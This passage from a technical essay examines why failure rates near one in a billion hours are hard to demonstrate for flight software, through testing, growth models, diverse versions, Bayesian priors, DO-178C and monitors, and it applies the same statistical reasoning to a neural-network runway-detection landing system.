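| Once per day | 1.3 years |
| Once per month | 16 days |

A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor belongs near the bottom of this table, and flight control belongs at the top.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports running an in-service control algorithm about a million times per second on one processor core. At ten inputs per second, 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation amount to about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ inputs, which a thousand cores could run through in 30 hours. Checking each result with a separate program reduced the rate to 320 tests per second per core. At that rate, the thousand cores would need about 11 years.

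For a small program, then, computing time no longer rules out the test, but choosing the inputs is harder. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, fewer than 3 inputs in 100 trillion trigger a fault, and the test would have to include those inputs in the same proportion as in actual use. No record of real flights is large enough to check a simulator to that accuracy. Most flight software also stores earlier inputs, so its response can depend on the whole flight so far.

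### Extrapolating from corrected faults

Developers normally correct each fault as they find it, and the program becomes more reliable. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it into the future. The extended curve is meant to justify a much lower failure rate than anyone has had time to observe.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.077 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the failure probability fell by a factor of about four with each correction. Developers would therefore have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

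Even that curve looks optimistic, because each of the last three corrections reduced the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5. At that rate, developers would have to remove about 70 faults instead of 23.

Littlewood explains that progress slows because faults that many inputs trigger tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them achieves less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. In tests of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

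A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault may be. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to growth models for safety-critical software. The cautious response is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the hours since the last change, which leads back to the zero-failure bound.

### Versions written by separate teams

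Redundancy makes aircraft hardware reliable enough, so engineers have tried it with software too. Because identical copies of a program would all contain the same faults, separate teams write their own versions from one specification, and the system chooses its output by a vote among the versions.

If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input per second, this gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and testers can still measure each version's own failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the same three versions could have any combined failure rate from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

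Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs each, and on average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. Versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. Other experiments had similar results.

One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. In an invented case, 1 input in 100 is hard. Each version fails on 7 per cent of the hard inputs and on none of the rest, which gives the same average of 0.07 per cent. Two versions then fail together with probability

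0.01 × 0.07² = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵,

which is a hundred times what independence would give (4.9 × 10⁻⁷). The pair is still 14 times better than one version alone. This fits the view in Littlewood and Rushby (2012), *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, that separately written versions do bring benefits, but that nobody can say how large they are for a particular system. Airbus uses such software for flight control, and Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure where it had done so.

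Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove the independence of failures between versions of unreliable programs, but can never establish it at the reliability aircraft need. Suppose that each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and that two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often than independence implies. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would still have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure.

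### What prior belief can contribute

Besides a program's test results, assessors know who wrote it, how simple it is and what earlier programs from the same team were like. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how far such knowledge could make up for missing hours of testing.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states a belief before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results. In one simple version, the prior is worth b hours of failure-free operation that the assessor credits to the program in advance. After T real hours without a failure, the chance of surviving t more is

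(b + T) ÷ (b + T + t).

If an assessor has no prior belief and sets b to zero, the program has exactly a one-half chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Aircraft need a much stronger conclusion. A claim that the probability of failure in the next hour is 10⁻⁹ requires b + T to be about 10⁹. If the tests lasted 10,000 hours, the prior would have to supply 99.999 per cent of that total.

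An assessor can therefore use prior belief to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ only if that belief was already close to 10⁻⁹ before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability an assessor can justify, but they did not think the increase was enough. They saw no existing way to validate such extreme requirements for complex software.

### DO-178C and the assurance levels

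Aviation authorities rely on development assurance for flight software instead of a failure rate. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains in *Introduction to DO-178C* that this is because there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures. For software, the industry follows DO-178C, a standard that lists objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing. The program's assurance level determines how many of them apply. A companion standard, ARP4754B, covers the system-level work that comes first (Grazebrook, 2025, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*).

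| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Many of the differences between levels concern thoroughness. At level C, for instance, tests must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the outcome.

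Rapita Systems prints a failure rate beside each software level, with 10⁻⁹ or less for level A. This rate is the limit for the failure condition that the software might cause, not the rate at which the software fails. DO-178C says that a level does not imply a failure rate. Moving from level B to level A adds 2 objectives and 12 independent checks, while the permitted rate of the failure condition falls by a factor of 100. There is no evidence that those extra activities make software fail a hundred times less often.

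The existing evidence is about averages. According to Littlewood and Rushby, some methods eliminate whole classes of faults, and others are known to improve reliability. But engineers know little about how much these methods help even on average, and almost nothing about how much a method helped a particular program.

Software developed to the higher levels has a good service record, and Littlewood and Rushby believe that this record supports using such software where failures must be extremely rare. The record is a reasonable basis for trusting the standard, but it does not show that the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that flew 3 × 10⁸ hours in its whole life without a software failure would establish only that the rate was below 10⁻⁸.

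Meeting DO-178C also does not help if the requirements are wrong, because developers verify a program against its requirements. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, with the one judged healthier in charge of sending commands. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not transmit. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to requirements for both systems that included a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy. MCAS similarly moved the stabiliser when its sensor reading was high, as Boeing had designed it to. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that such unintended behaviour is often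 more serious than the loss of a function.

Leaving software without a failure rate also creates a problem for analysts, who have to enter a value for it when they combine failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives an example in which an accident happens if the software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component has a rate of 10⁻⁵.

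| Rate entered for the software | Software and backup both fail | Third part fails | Where an engineer would look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ (a placeholder) | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁵ | Third part |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | Software and backup |
| 1 (always fails) | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | Backup |

If the true rate is 10⁻², an engineer who used the placeholder would spend money improving the third part while the software and its backup caused ten of every eleven accidents. Even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would have led to a better decision.

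### When testing is enough

Ashmore argues that engineers can obtain such estimates more often than they assume. For a program that acts on demand, 4.61 million successful tests support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99 per cent confidence, and a modern computer can easily run that many tests of a small program.

Some programs are small enough to test completely. An algorithm whose inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs. At Ashmore's speed of 320 tests per second per core, 32 cores could test them all in less than four hours. If every answer is correct, the probability of failure is zero whatever the operational profile. However, the requirements could still be wrong, and the real hardware could behave differently from the test computer.

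Testing every input soon becomes impractical. A fourth 8-bit number would extend the test to 39 days, and a program with two 32-bit inputs would take 57 million years. For larger programs, Ashmore suggests testing only the inputs that matter most. If a monitor has to act in a few million situations, a tester can test them all and show that it always acts when it should. These tests don't show how often the monitor would act when it should not.

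Ashmore concedes that the statistical method does not suit most software that runs continuously. For such software, supporting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, and aircraft need a rate a thousand times lower.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference makes better use of prior belief. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can justify. In this method, the assessor states only a few probabilities, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

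Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution and show how much the caution costs. In one of their examples, a program must have a 99.01 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. An assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely would accept it after k successful demands if

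(k + 1) ÷ (k + 47) ≥ 0.9901,

which takes 4,602 demands. A cautious assessor keeps only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴. The number of demands then rises to 46,861. Most of the apparent strength of the first result came from details of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

The method can also include a belief that the program has no faults at all. Their formula for this case can be applied to flight software by treating each hour as one demand. Let q be the prior probability that the software has no relevant fault, and assume nothing about how often it fails if it has one. After T hours without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure in the next hour is roughly

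(1 − q) ÷ q × 0.37 ÷ T, when q is close to 1.

The worst case is a fault that appears about once in T hours, because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one adds little risk.

| Prior probability of no fault | Failure-free hours needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.99% | 37,000 |

Starting from a prior belief about the software is the most promising route to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but it works only for an assessor who is already 99.99 per cent sure that the software is perfect. That assessor would need 37,000 hours of flight, which a handful of aircraft can provide, whereas an assessor with no prior belief would need a billion.

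Such confidence is hard to justify. To support it from experience alone, at the 95 per cent level, an assessor would need about 30,000 comparable programs, all found to be free of faults. No manufacturer has produced that many. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* explores how to use the records of earlier, similar systems as this kind of evidence. Littlewood and Rushby find it credible that a very simple program, verified mathematically by its developers, has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 of containing a fault. They add that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

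The result is also fragile. A single failure proves the program has a fault, and if the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty program fails, the reliability the method guarantees falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad avoid this by adding statements about the possible failure probabilities. They also report that small departures from the assumption of independent tests can have a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds for assessors who doubt that assumption. Salako and Muhammad still say that demonstrating extremely high reliability is often infeasible.

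### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby apply the possibility of perfection to systems with two channels. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either channel can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The second channel is much simpler and does not depend on software, so an assessor might believe that its design has no faults.

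If both channels might fail occasionally, their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, as the experiments with separate versions showed. But multiplication is valid if pA is the probability that channel A fails on a random demand and pB is the probability that channel B has any fault at all. The system can fail only if A fails and B has a fault, and the pessimistic assumption is that a faulty B fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about its design and gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand, so the probability that the system fails is at most pA × pB.

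The difficulty returns when assessors estimate the two numbers. If the designers misunderstood what the system should do, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes:

probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If developers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵. Beyond this point, better software makes almost no difference, because doubts about the requirements account for nearly all of the total. An alternative method avoids the term C by combining levels of confidence. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that pB is too can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a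 later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, weakens the claim for channel B from perfect to "quasi-perfect".

Aircraft usually have no safe state equivalent to shutting down a reactor, so the simple channel acts as a monitor that disconnects the complex channel if something goes wrong, and another system takes over. Experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe had recommended such measures because they doubted that development assurance alone could give enough confidence. Industry guidance already allows a level C channel with a level A monitor to count as a level A system.

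If the complex channel fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour and the monitor has a fault with probability 10⁻³, undetected failures occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, plus the rate of failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor. This is the best quantitative case for aircraft software, because testers might establish the 10⁻⁶ figure with a few million hours of operation. But the shared parts must also fail less than once in a billion hours.

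*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, adapts the argument to software that runs continuously, such as fly-by-wire control, but only for failures to finish a calculation in time. If the complex channel missed one deadline in 1,000 hours, even a simple channel with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault would bring the rate down only to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

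A monitor can also cause harm by intervening wrongly. In May 1997, an American Airlines A300 stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had not expected an aircraft to roll that fast.

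### Software that is proven in use

Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has already run for a long time elsewhere. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical case, in which a client has logs of 10⁸ hours of an operating system without a failure of the relevant function. The zero-failure bound would give a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They say that simply putting in the numbers like this generally does not work, because the bound holds only under strict conditions:

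- The program's response depends only on the current input, or the program returns to a known state before each new task.
- The probability of failure stays constant over time.
- The records include every real failure, even one that another failure masked.
- Inputs in the new use follow exactly the same distribution as in the old one.
- Nothing outside the recorded inputs affects the program.

An operating system can break the first condition unexpectedly. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, to use as a source of random numbers, so traces of one run carry over into the next.

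Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the program stops performing its normal function. The old users never entered that combination, so it does not appear in the logs. If it occurs by chance once in 10,000 hours of the new use, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 3,000 times the rate the client claimed, although the two distributions differ in only one input.

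For an operating system, they go further and treat everything that happens between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Since such a sequence almost never repeats, they doubt that anyone could show the required match. This seems too strict, because a statistical claim requires only that future sequences come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, not that they repeat them.

The requirement of identical distributions can also be relaxed if no input is more than r times as common in the new use as in the old. The formula for p shows that the failure rate per input is then at most r times as high. If inputs arrive at the same pace and r is 5, the client's claim would weaken from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which may still be useful. But if the new use includes an input that never occurred in the old, r has no upper limit and the old record supports no claim. The client would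 have to show by other means that the program handles that input correctly.

The last condition can fail even when the developer knows the program well. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer had tried to make sure that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A log of the program's intended inputs would not have shown the dependence.

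## A neural network that finds the runway: from test images to a rate per landing

Developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules line by line. They collect examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the correct ones. Reviewers cannot check each parameter against a requirement, as they can with a line of code. Most of the evidence that a network works therefore comes from testing it on examples, and anyone seeking certification has to turn those results into a claim about flights.

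European and American authorities have both examined this problem using a system that finds the runway in camera images. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed it to help small aircraft land in daylight without radio beams or satellite signals. EASA and Daedalean published a joint study in 2020 that used the landing system as its example, and a second in 2021 about a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) republished the second study with an additional appendix. The two studies proposed a development process with extra steps for collecting data, training a network and checking what it has learned.

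The FAA and Daedalean then tried the process on the landing system itself. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, the data and a series of flight tests. The FAA made the study public in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022).

### The landing system and its data

A camera on the aircraft takes six images per second. One network finds runways in each image. A second network receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway and estimates six quantities that describe how the runway appears, such as the angle between its sides. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a model of how the aircraft moves, smooths the result.

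The second network is an ensemble of four networks, trained from different random starting points. Each one also estimates its own uncertainty, and disagreement among the four adds to the total uncertainty.

Daedalean designed the system to work between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 and 0.6 km) from the runway, in daylight, with at least 4 km of visibility and clear runway markings. These conditions are its operational design domain.

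The developers collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports and marked the runway in each by hand, which took about 20 seconds per image. They added 30,000 synthetic images from a computer model. They held back several sets of about 2,000 images to check the network during development. The table shows the network's errors on these sets after 275 rounds of training. It covers one of the six quantities, the position of the near end of the runway.

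| Images held back from training | Median error, in pixels | Error exceeded by 1 image in 20, in pixels | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Random synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
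| Runways the network had never seen | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

Images in the first row may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the network would perform on new flights. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was eleven times as large, and the network was overconfident. If its uncertainty estimates had been correct, about 68 per cent of errors would have fallen within them, but only 27 per cent did. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. Any single error rate for this network would depend mainly on how many images came from each row.

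On 31 March 2021, Daedalean tested the system in Florida on two flights with eighteen approaches, some to runways absent from the network's training data. The system gave useful guidance on most approaches. On two approaches to an unfamiliar runway, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly and wrongly identified a river with two bridges as a runway. On another approach, an error in the database's runway width caused it to underestimate distance and height. In the evening, when the light was outside its intended conditions, the system failed to detect a runway that FAA pilots could see.

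Eighteen approaches without dangerous guidance would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk is below about 15 per cent per approach. A stronger claim has to be based on the much larger number of images.

### What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a statement that, with a given confidence, a model's error on new inputs exceeds its measured error by no more than a given amount. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound for a network that the developers have finished before the test begins. If they test it on n images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate differs from the measured one by no more than

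ε = √[ln(2/δ) ÷ (2n)].

The inequality requires no knowledge of how the network works or which images are difficult. But it assumes that the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the images the network will process in operation.

With 20,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 1 percentage point. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ images. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many because it has to hold for any measured error rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. If the network makes no errors, the zero-failure bound used for flight software requires only 3 × 10⁹ images, but marking them by hand would still take about 17 million hours of work.

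### Why bounds for large networks are loose

Test images are expensive, so researchers have tried to derive bounds from the training images instead. But training selects a network that does well on those same images, so a valid bound has to cover every network that training could have selected.

Each of Daedalean's four networks has about 2.25 million parameters. If the computer stores each one in 32 bits, there are 2^(72,000,000) possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives

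ε = √[(72,000,000 × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ (2n)],

which for 200,000 images is about 11. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is no more than 1,100 percentage points above the measured one, which is no information at all.

Real networks do much better than this, because training does not pick freely among all the possibilities. Newer bounds use this, for instance by showing that a much smaller network would do nearly the same job, but they are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound by Zhou and colleagues that guaranteed just over 5 per cent accuracy for networks that correctly classified 65 per cent of a large collection of photographs. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend using such bounds to look for signs of memorisation and relying on separate test images for the performance claim.

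Their own bound is an example of the second approach. They divided each error by the ensemble's uncertainty estimate and assumed that the results followed a bell curve. They calculated that, with a million test images, the true average of these scaled errors would lie within 0.03 of the measured average, with a 1 in 10 million chance that any of their bounds was wrong.

That result is precise but hypothetical, because the developers did not have a million test images. They took the averages from their validation images and assumed that a million images would give the same values. They also left out one runway where the errors were clearly biased. The bound applies to the average and spread of the errors, whereas a dangerous landing would come from a rare large error. To estimate how often such errors occur, an analyst has to assume that the errors follow a bell curve even far from its centre,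 and the data departed from the curve mostly at the extremes. Simulated touchdowns raise the same difficulty.

### Images from the same approach

Successive images of a runway look nearly alike, so if glare or an unusual marking confuses the network in one image, it will probably do so in the next.

Suppose developers test a network on 20,000 images from 200 approaches and find no failures. If the images are independent, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 3 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per image. If errors persist through an approach, the test amounts to only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 × 10⁻² per approach.

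These two figures do not yet contradict each other. An approach in this test has 100 images, so a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per image also means that about 1.5 per cent of approaches contain at least one bad image. The gap opens when an analyst argues that one bad image does no harm because the filter smooths it out. If only three bad images in a row are dangerous, and images are independent, the risk per approach is

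98 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

since there are 98 places in the approach where a run of three could begin. Two hundred approaches would then appear to support a rate below one in a billion. If errors persist, the same test supports only 1.5 × 10⁻², which is about 45 million times higher.

Balduzzi and colleagues found that, on average, two images had to be about three seconds apart, or 18 images at six per second, before their errors were effectively unrelated. A million images would then count as about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin of 0.03 in their bound would widen to 0.12.

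Three seconds is probably too short. The formula first subtracts each series' average error, so it does not count an error that stays the same throughout an approach as correlation. The three-second average also comes from training approaches, where the network performs best. On one validation approach at Buochs, the figure for one of the six quantities was six seconds.

Approaches may not be independent of one another either. To prepare for the flight tests, Daedalean made three flights in Florida and recorded about 40 approaches, 25 of them to the same runway. The approaches produced about 20,000 images. The developers used the recordings mainly for training, but suppose they had kept them all for a test and the network had made no errors.

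| What counts as one independent trial | Number of trials | Highest failure rate consistent with the test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Three seconds of flight | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| An approach | 40 | 7% |
| A flight | 3 | 63% |

The right row depends on what causes the errors. Random camera noise changes with every image, the sun's position stays much the same during an approach, and the weather may last for a whole flight. The results for unfamiliar runways suggest that some errors are caused by the runway itself. If so, the number of runways matters most. Even with a perfect result at 14 airports, the network could fail at 19 per cent of all airports.

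A developer can avoid that last problem by approving the system only for runways where it has passed a test. This would not be a great burden, because the system already needs a database entry for every runway. But it would give up much of the advantage of a network that can recognise runways it has never seen.

### Multiplying over successive images

The landing system drops a runway from its list when the first network has missed it in a certain number of images in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the probability that this would happen within five minutes if the network missed 10 per cent of images, independently of each other. The probability is 0.016 if five successive misses are enough, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if ten are needed. They assume independence for simplicity and state that a complete assessment would include correlation.

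Including it changes the answer greatly. Suppose the network still misses 10 per cent of images, but after each miss it has a 90 per cent chance of missing the next image too. A run of misses then lasts ten images on average, or 1.7 seconds. By Balduzzi and colleagues' measure, these errors are correlated over 2.8 seconds, close to what they found for the other network.

| Misses in a row before the system drops the runway | Expected losses in five minutes, independent misses | Expected losses in five minutes, persistent misses |
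|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.00000016 | 7 |

Waiting for ten images instead of five reduces the losses by a factor of 100,000 if misses are independent, but by less than half if they are persistent. A test that reported only the share of missed images would not show which case applies.

False detections raise the same issue. The system follows an object that is not a runway only if the network detects it several times in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues show that random false detections are very unlikely to occur in a row. But a real object that resembles a runway will produce a false detection in image after image. The paper excludes such cases from the calculation, as errors that better training data should remove. However, the false detections in the flight tests, including the river with two bridges, were of this kind.

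The Kalman filter also assumes that errors are independent from one moment to the next. Averaging 18 measurements reduces the error by a factor of about four if their errors are independent, but not at all if they all share the same error. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated the filter's output on two invented approaches, 20 times each, and found no large errors. But they drew a new random error for every image, so the simulation could not show the effect of an error that persists from one image to the next. Replaying whole recorded approaches through the network and the filter would preserve the real correlation between errors, but each approach would count as only one trial.

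### When operation differs from the test

The share of landings in each condition will differ between the test and later operation. Let w(c) be the share of test approaches in condition c, v(c) the share in operation, and p(c) the probability of failure in that condition. As with software reused in a new setting, the test result still gives a limit if no condition is more than B times as frequent in operation as in the test:

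operational rate = Σ v(c) × p(c) ≤ B × Σ w(c) × p(c) = B × tested rate.

The bound is useful because nobody has to know which conditions are difficult for the network.

For example, 30,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error would support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Suppose the pilot faced a low sun on 1 per cent of them, but would face it on 20 per cent of approaches at an airport with a west-facing runway and many evening arrivals. B is then at least 20, and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻³. The actual rate would reach that value only if all the failures happened in low sun. If the network failed equally often in all conditions, the rate would still be 10⁻⁴.

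The developer can limit B when planning the test. If the test has 50 conditions with an equal number of approaches in each, no condition can be more than 50 times as frequent in operation as in the test, since its share cannot exceed 100 per cent. With 3,000 approaches per condition and no failures, the rate would be below 10⁻³ for every airline. This requires 150,000 approaches, but the claim no longer depends on a forecast of where airlines will fly.

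The bound's weak point is how conditions are defined. The formula assumes that p(c) is the same in the test and in operation. This may not hold for "low sun", because glare on a wet runway differs from glare on a dry one. Dividing conditions more finely makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes B larger and harder to estimate. If every image were its own condition, B would have no limit, because no image from operation would exactly match a test image.

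Some of the shares are easy to obtain. An airline's timetable and the runway's direction are enough to calculate how often the sun is low and ahead of the aircraft. But there may be no data on how often runway markings are worn or there are confusing roads beside the runway.

### Conditions that no test has sampled

For a condition that never occurs in the test, B has no limit, but a cautious analyst can assume that the network always fails there. If a share u of operational landings falls in such conditions, then

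operational rate ≤ B × (tested rate) + u,

where B now covers only the sampled conditions. More testing in familiar conditions cannot bring the total below u.

To look for gaps in their data, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions relative to the runway into 1,000 combinations and found that about 700 contained at least one image. Most of the empty combinations were dangerous to fly, such as being close to the runway while pointing well away from it. The data also contained no deserts and no runways wider than 50 metres, and too little bad weather. If even one landing in 1,000 passed through an empty combination, u would be 10⁻³, a million times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

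A developer can reduce u by making the system withhold guidance in unsampled conditions. Missing guidance is usually much less dangerous than wrong guidance. Daedalean's design includes checks for this purpose, for example on the brightness and sharpness of the image and on the aircraft's approximate position. But the checks only cover conditions that somebody thought to measure.

Synthetic images can fill the gaps cheaply and safely, and the correct answer for each one is known exactly. But they add a different uncertainty, because the network may fail at a different rate on synthetic images of a desert runway than on real ones. Daedalean's network made smaller errors on its synthetic images. Its error exceeded 7.1 pixels on 1 in 20 synthetic images, and 18.3 pixels on 1 in 20 random real images.

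The bound with B cannot correct for this because it assumes that the two kinds of image are equally difficult within each condition. A developer could measure how much worse the network does on real images in conditions where both kinds exist, then apply the same factor to the deserts. For the errors above, that factor would be about 2.6, but it might not hold in a new setting. A failure on a synthetic image still shows developers where to look, but a success is much weaker evidence.

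### From a safety target to a requirement for each image

One can also start from a permitted failure rate and work out the accuracy that the network needs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example from NASA's Ames Research Center. A network on a taxiing aircraft recognises no-entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are about to enter a restricted area.

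Pai classes a missing warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the crew should see the sign themselves. A fault tree adapted from an earlier study assigns part of that limit, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs the network misses. With an average of two signs per flight, this leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign.

The system examines 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network has detected it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses 7 or more. If each image has a probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

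P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai requires the network to achieve 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. To confirm this with a margin of half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, Hoeffding's inequality calls for 26,393 independent test images at 99.9 per cent confidence.

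A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent across images of the same sign. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the network never recognises it, and the network always recognises the others. The network still misses 10 per cent of images and meets its requirement, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

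Pai acknowledges that images in a sequence are not independent, but defends the method. Pai first argues that random failures lie between the worst case, in which the network is always wrong, and the ideal, in which it is always right, so requirements based on them are the minimum. But persistent failures also lie between those extremes, and they are worse than random failures with the same average failure rate. Pai also argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that testers must verify them with realistic, correlated images.

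This second defence is sound as long as the testers check the requirement for whole signs as well as the one for single images. Showing directly that the system misses fewer than 1 sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 encounters with signs and no failures. The 26,393 images amount to only about 2,200 encounters. The single-image requirement is therefore a useful early check, but it cannot replace the longer test.

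### Dividing the target between the network, a monitor and other sensors

In Pai's example, the network is the only channel, so it has to meet its target alone, which is possible for a minor failure condition. The landing system's target is harder to meet because its failures are more serious. Balduzzi and colleagues class undetected wrong guidance as major when the system only advises a pilot, and as catastrophic when it steers an autonomous aircraft, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. They add that the autonomous design would need an independent monitor.

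On the scale for airliners, the catastrophic limit comes to 10⁻⁹ per landing. The designer can divide this among three safeguards:

P(undetected wrong guidance) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network is wrong) × P(other sensors fail to reveal it, given both).

If each factor is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁹. About 3,000 failure-free trials would support each factor, which makes the division look practical.

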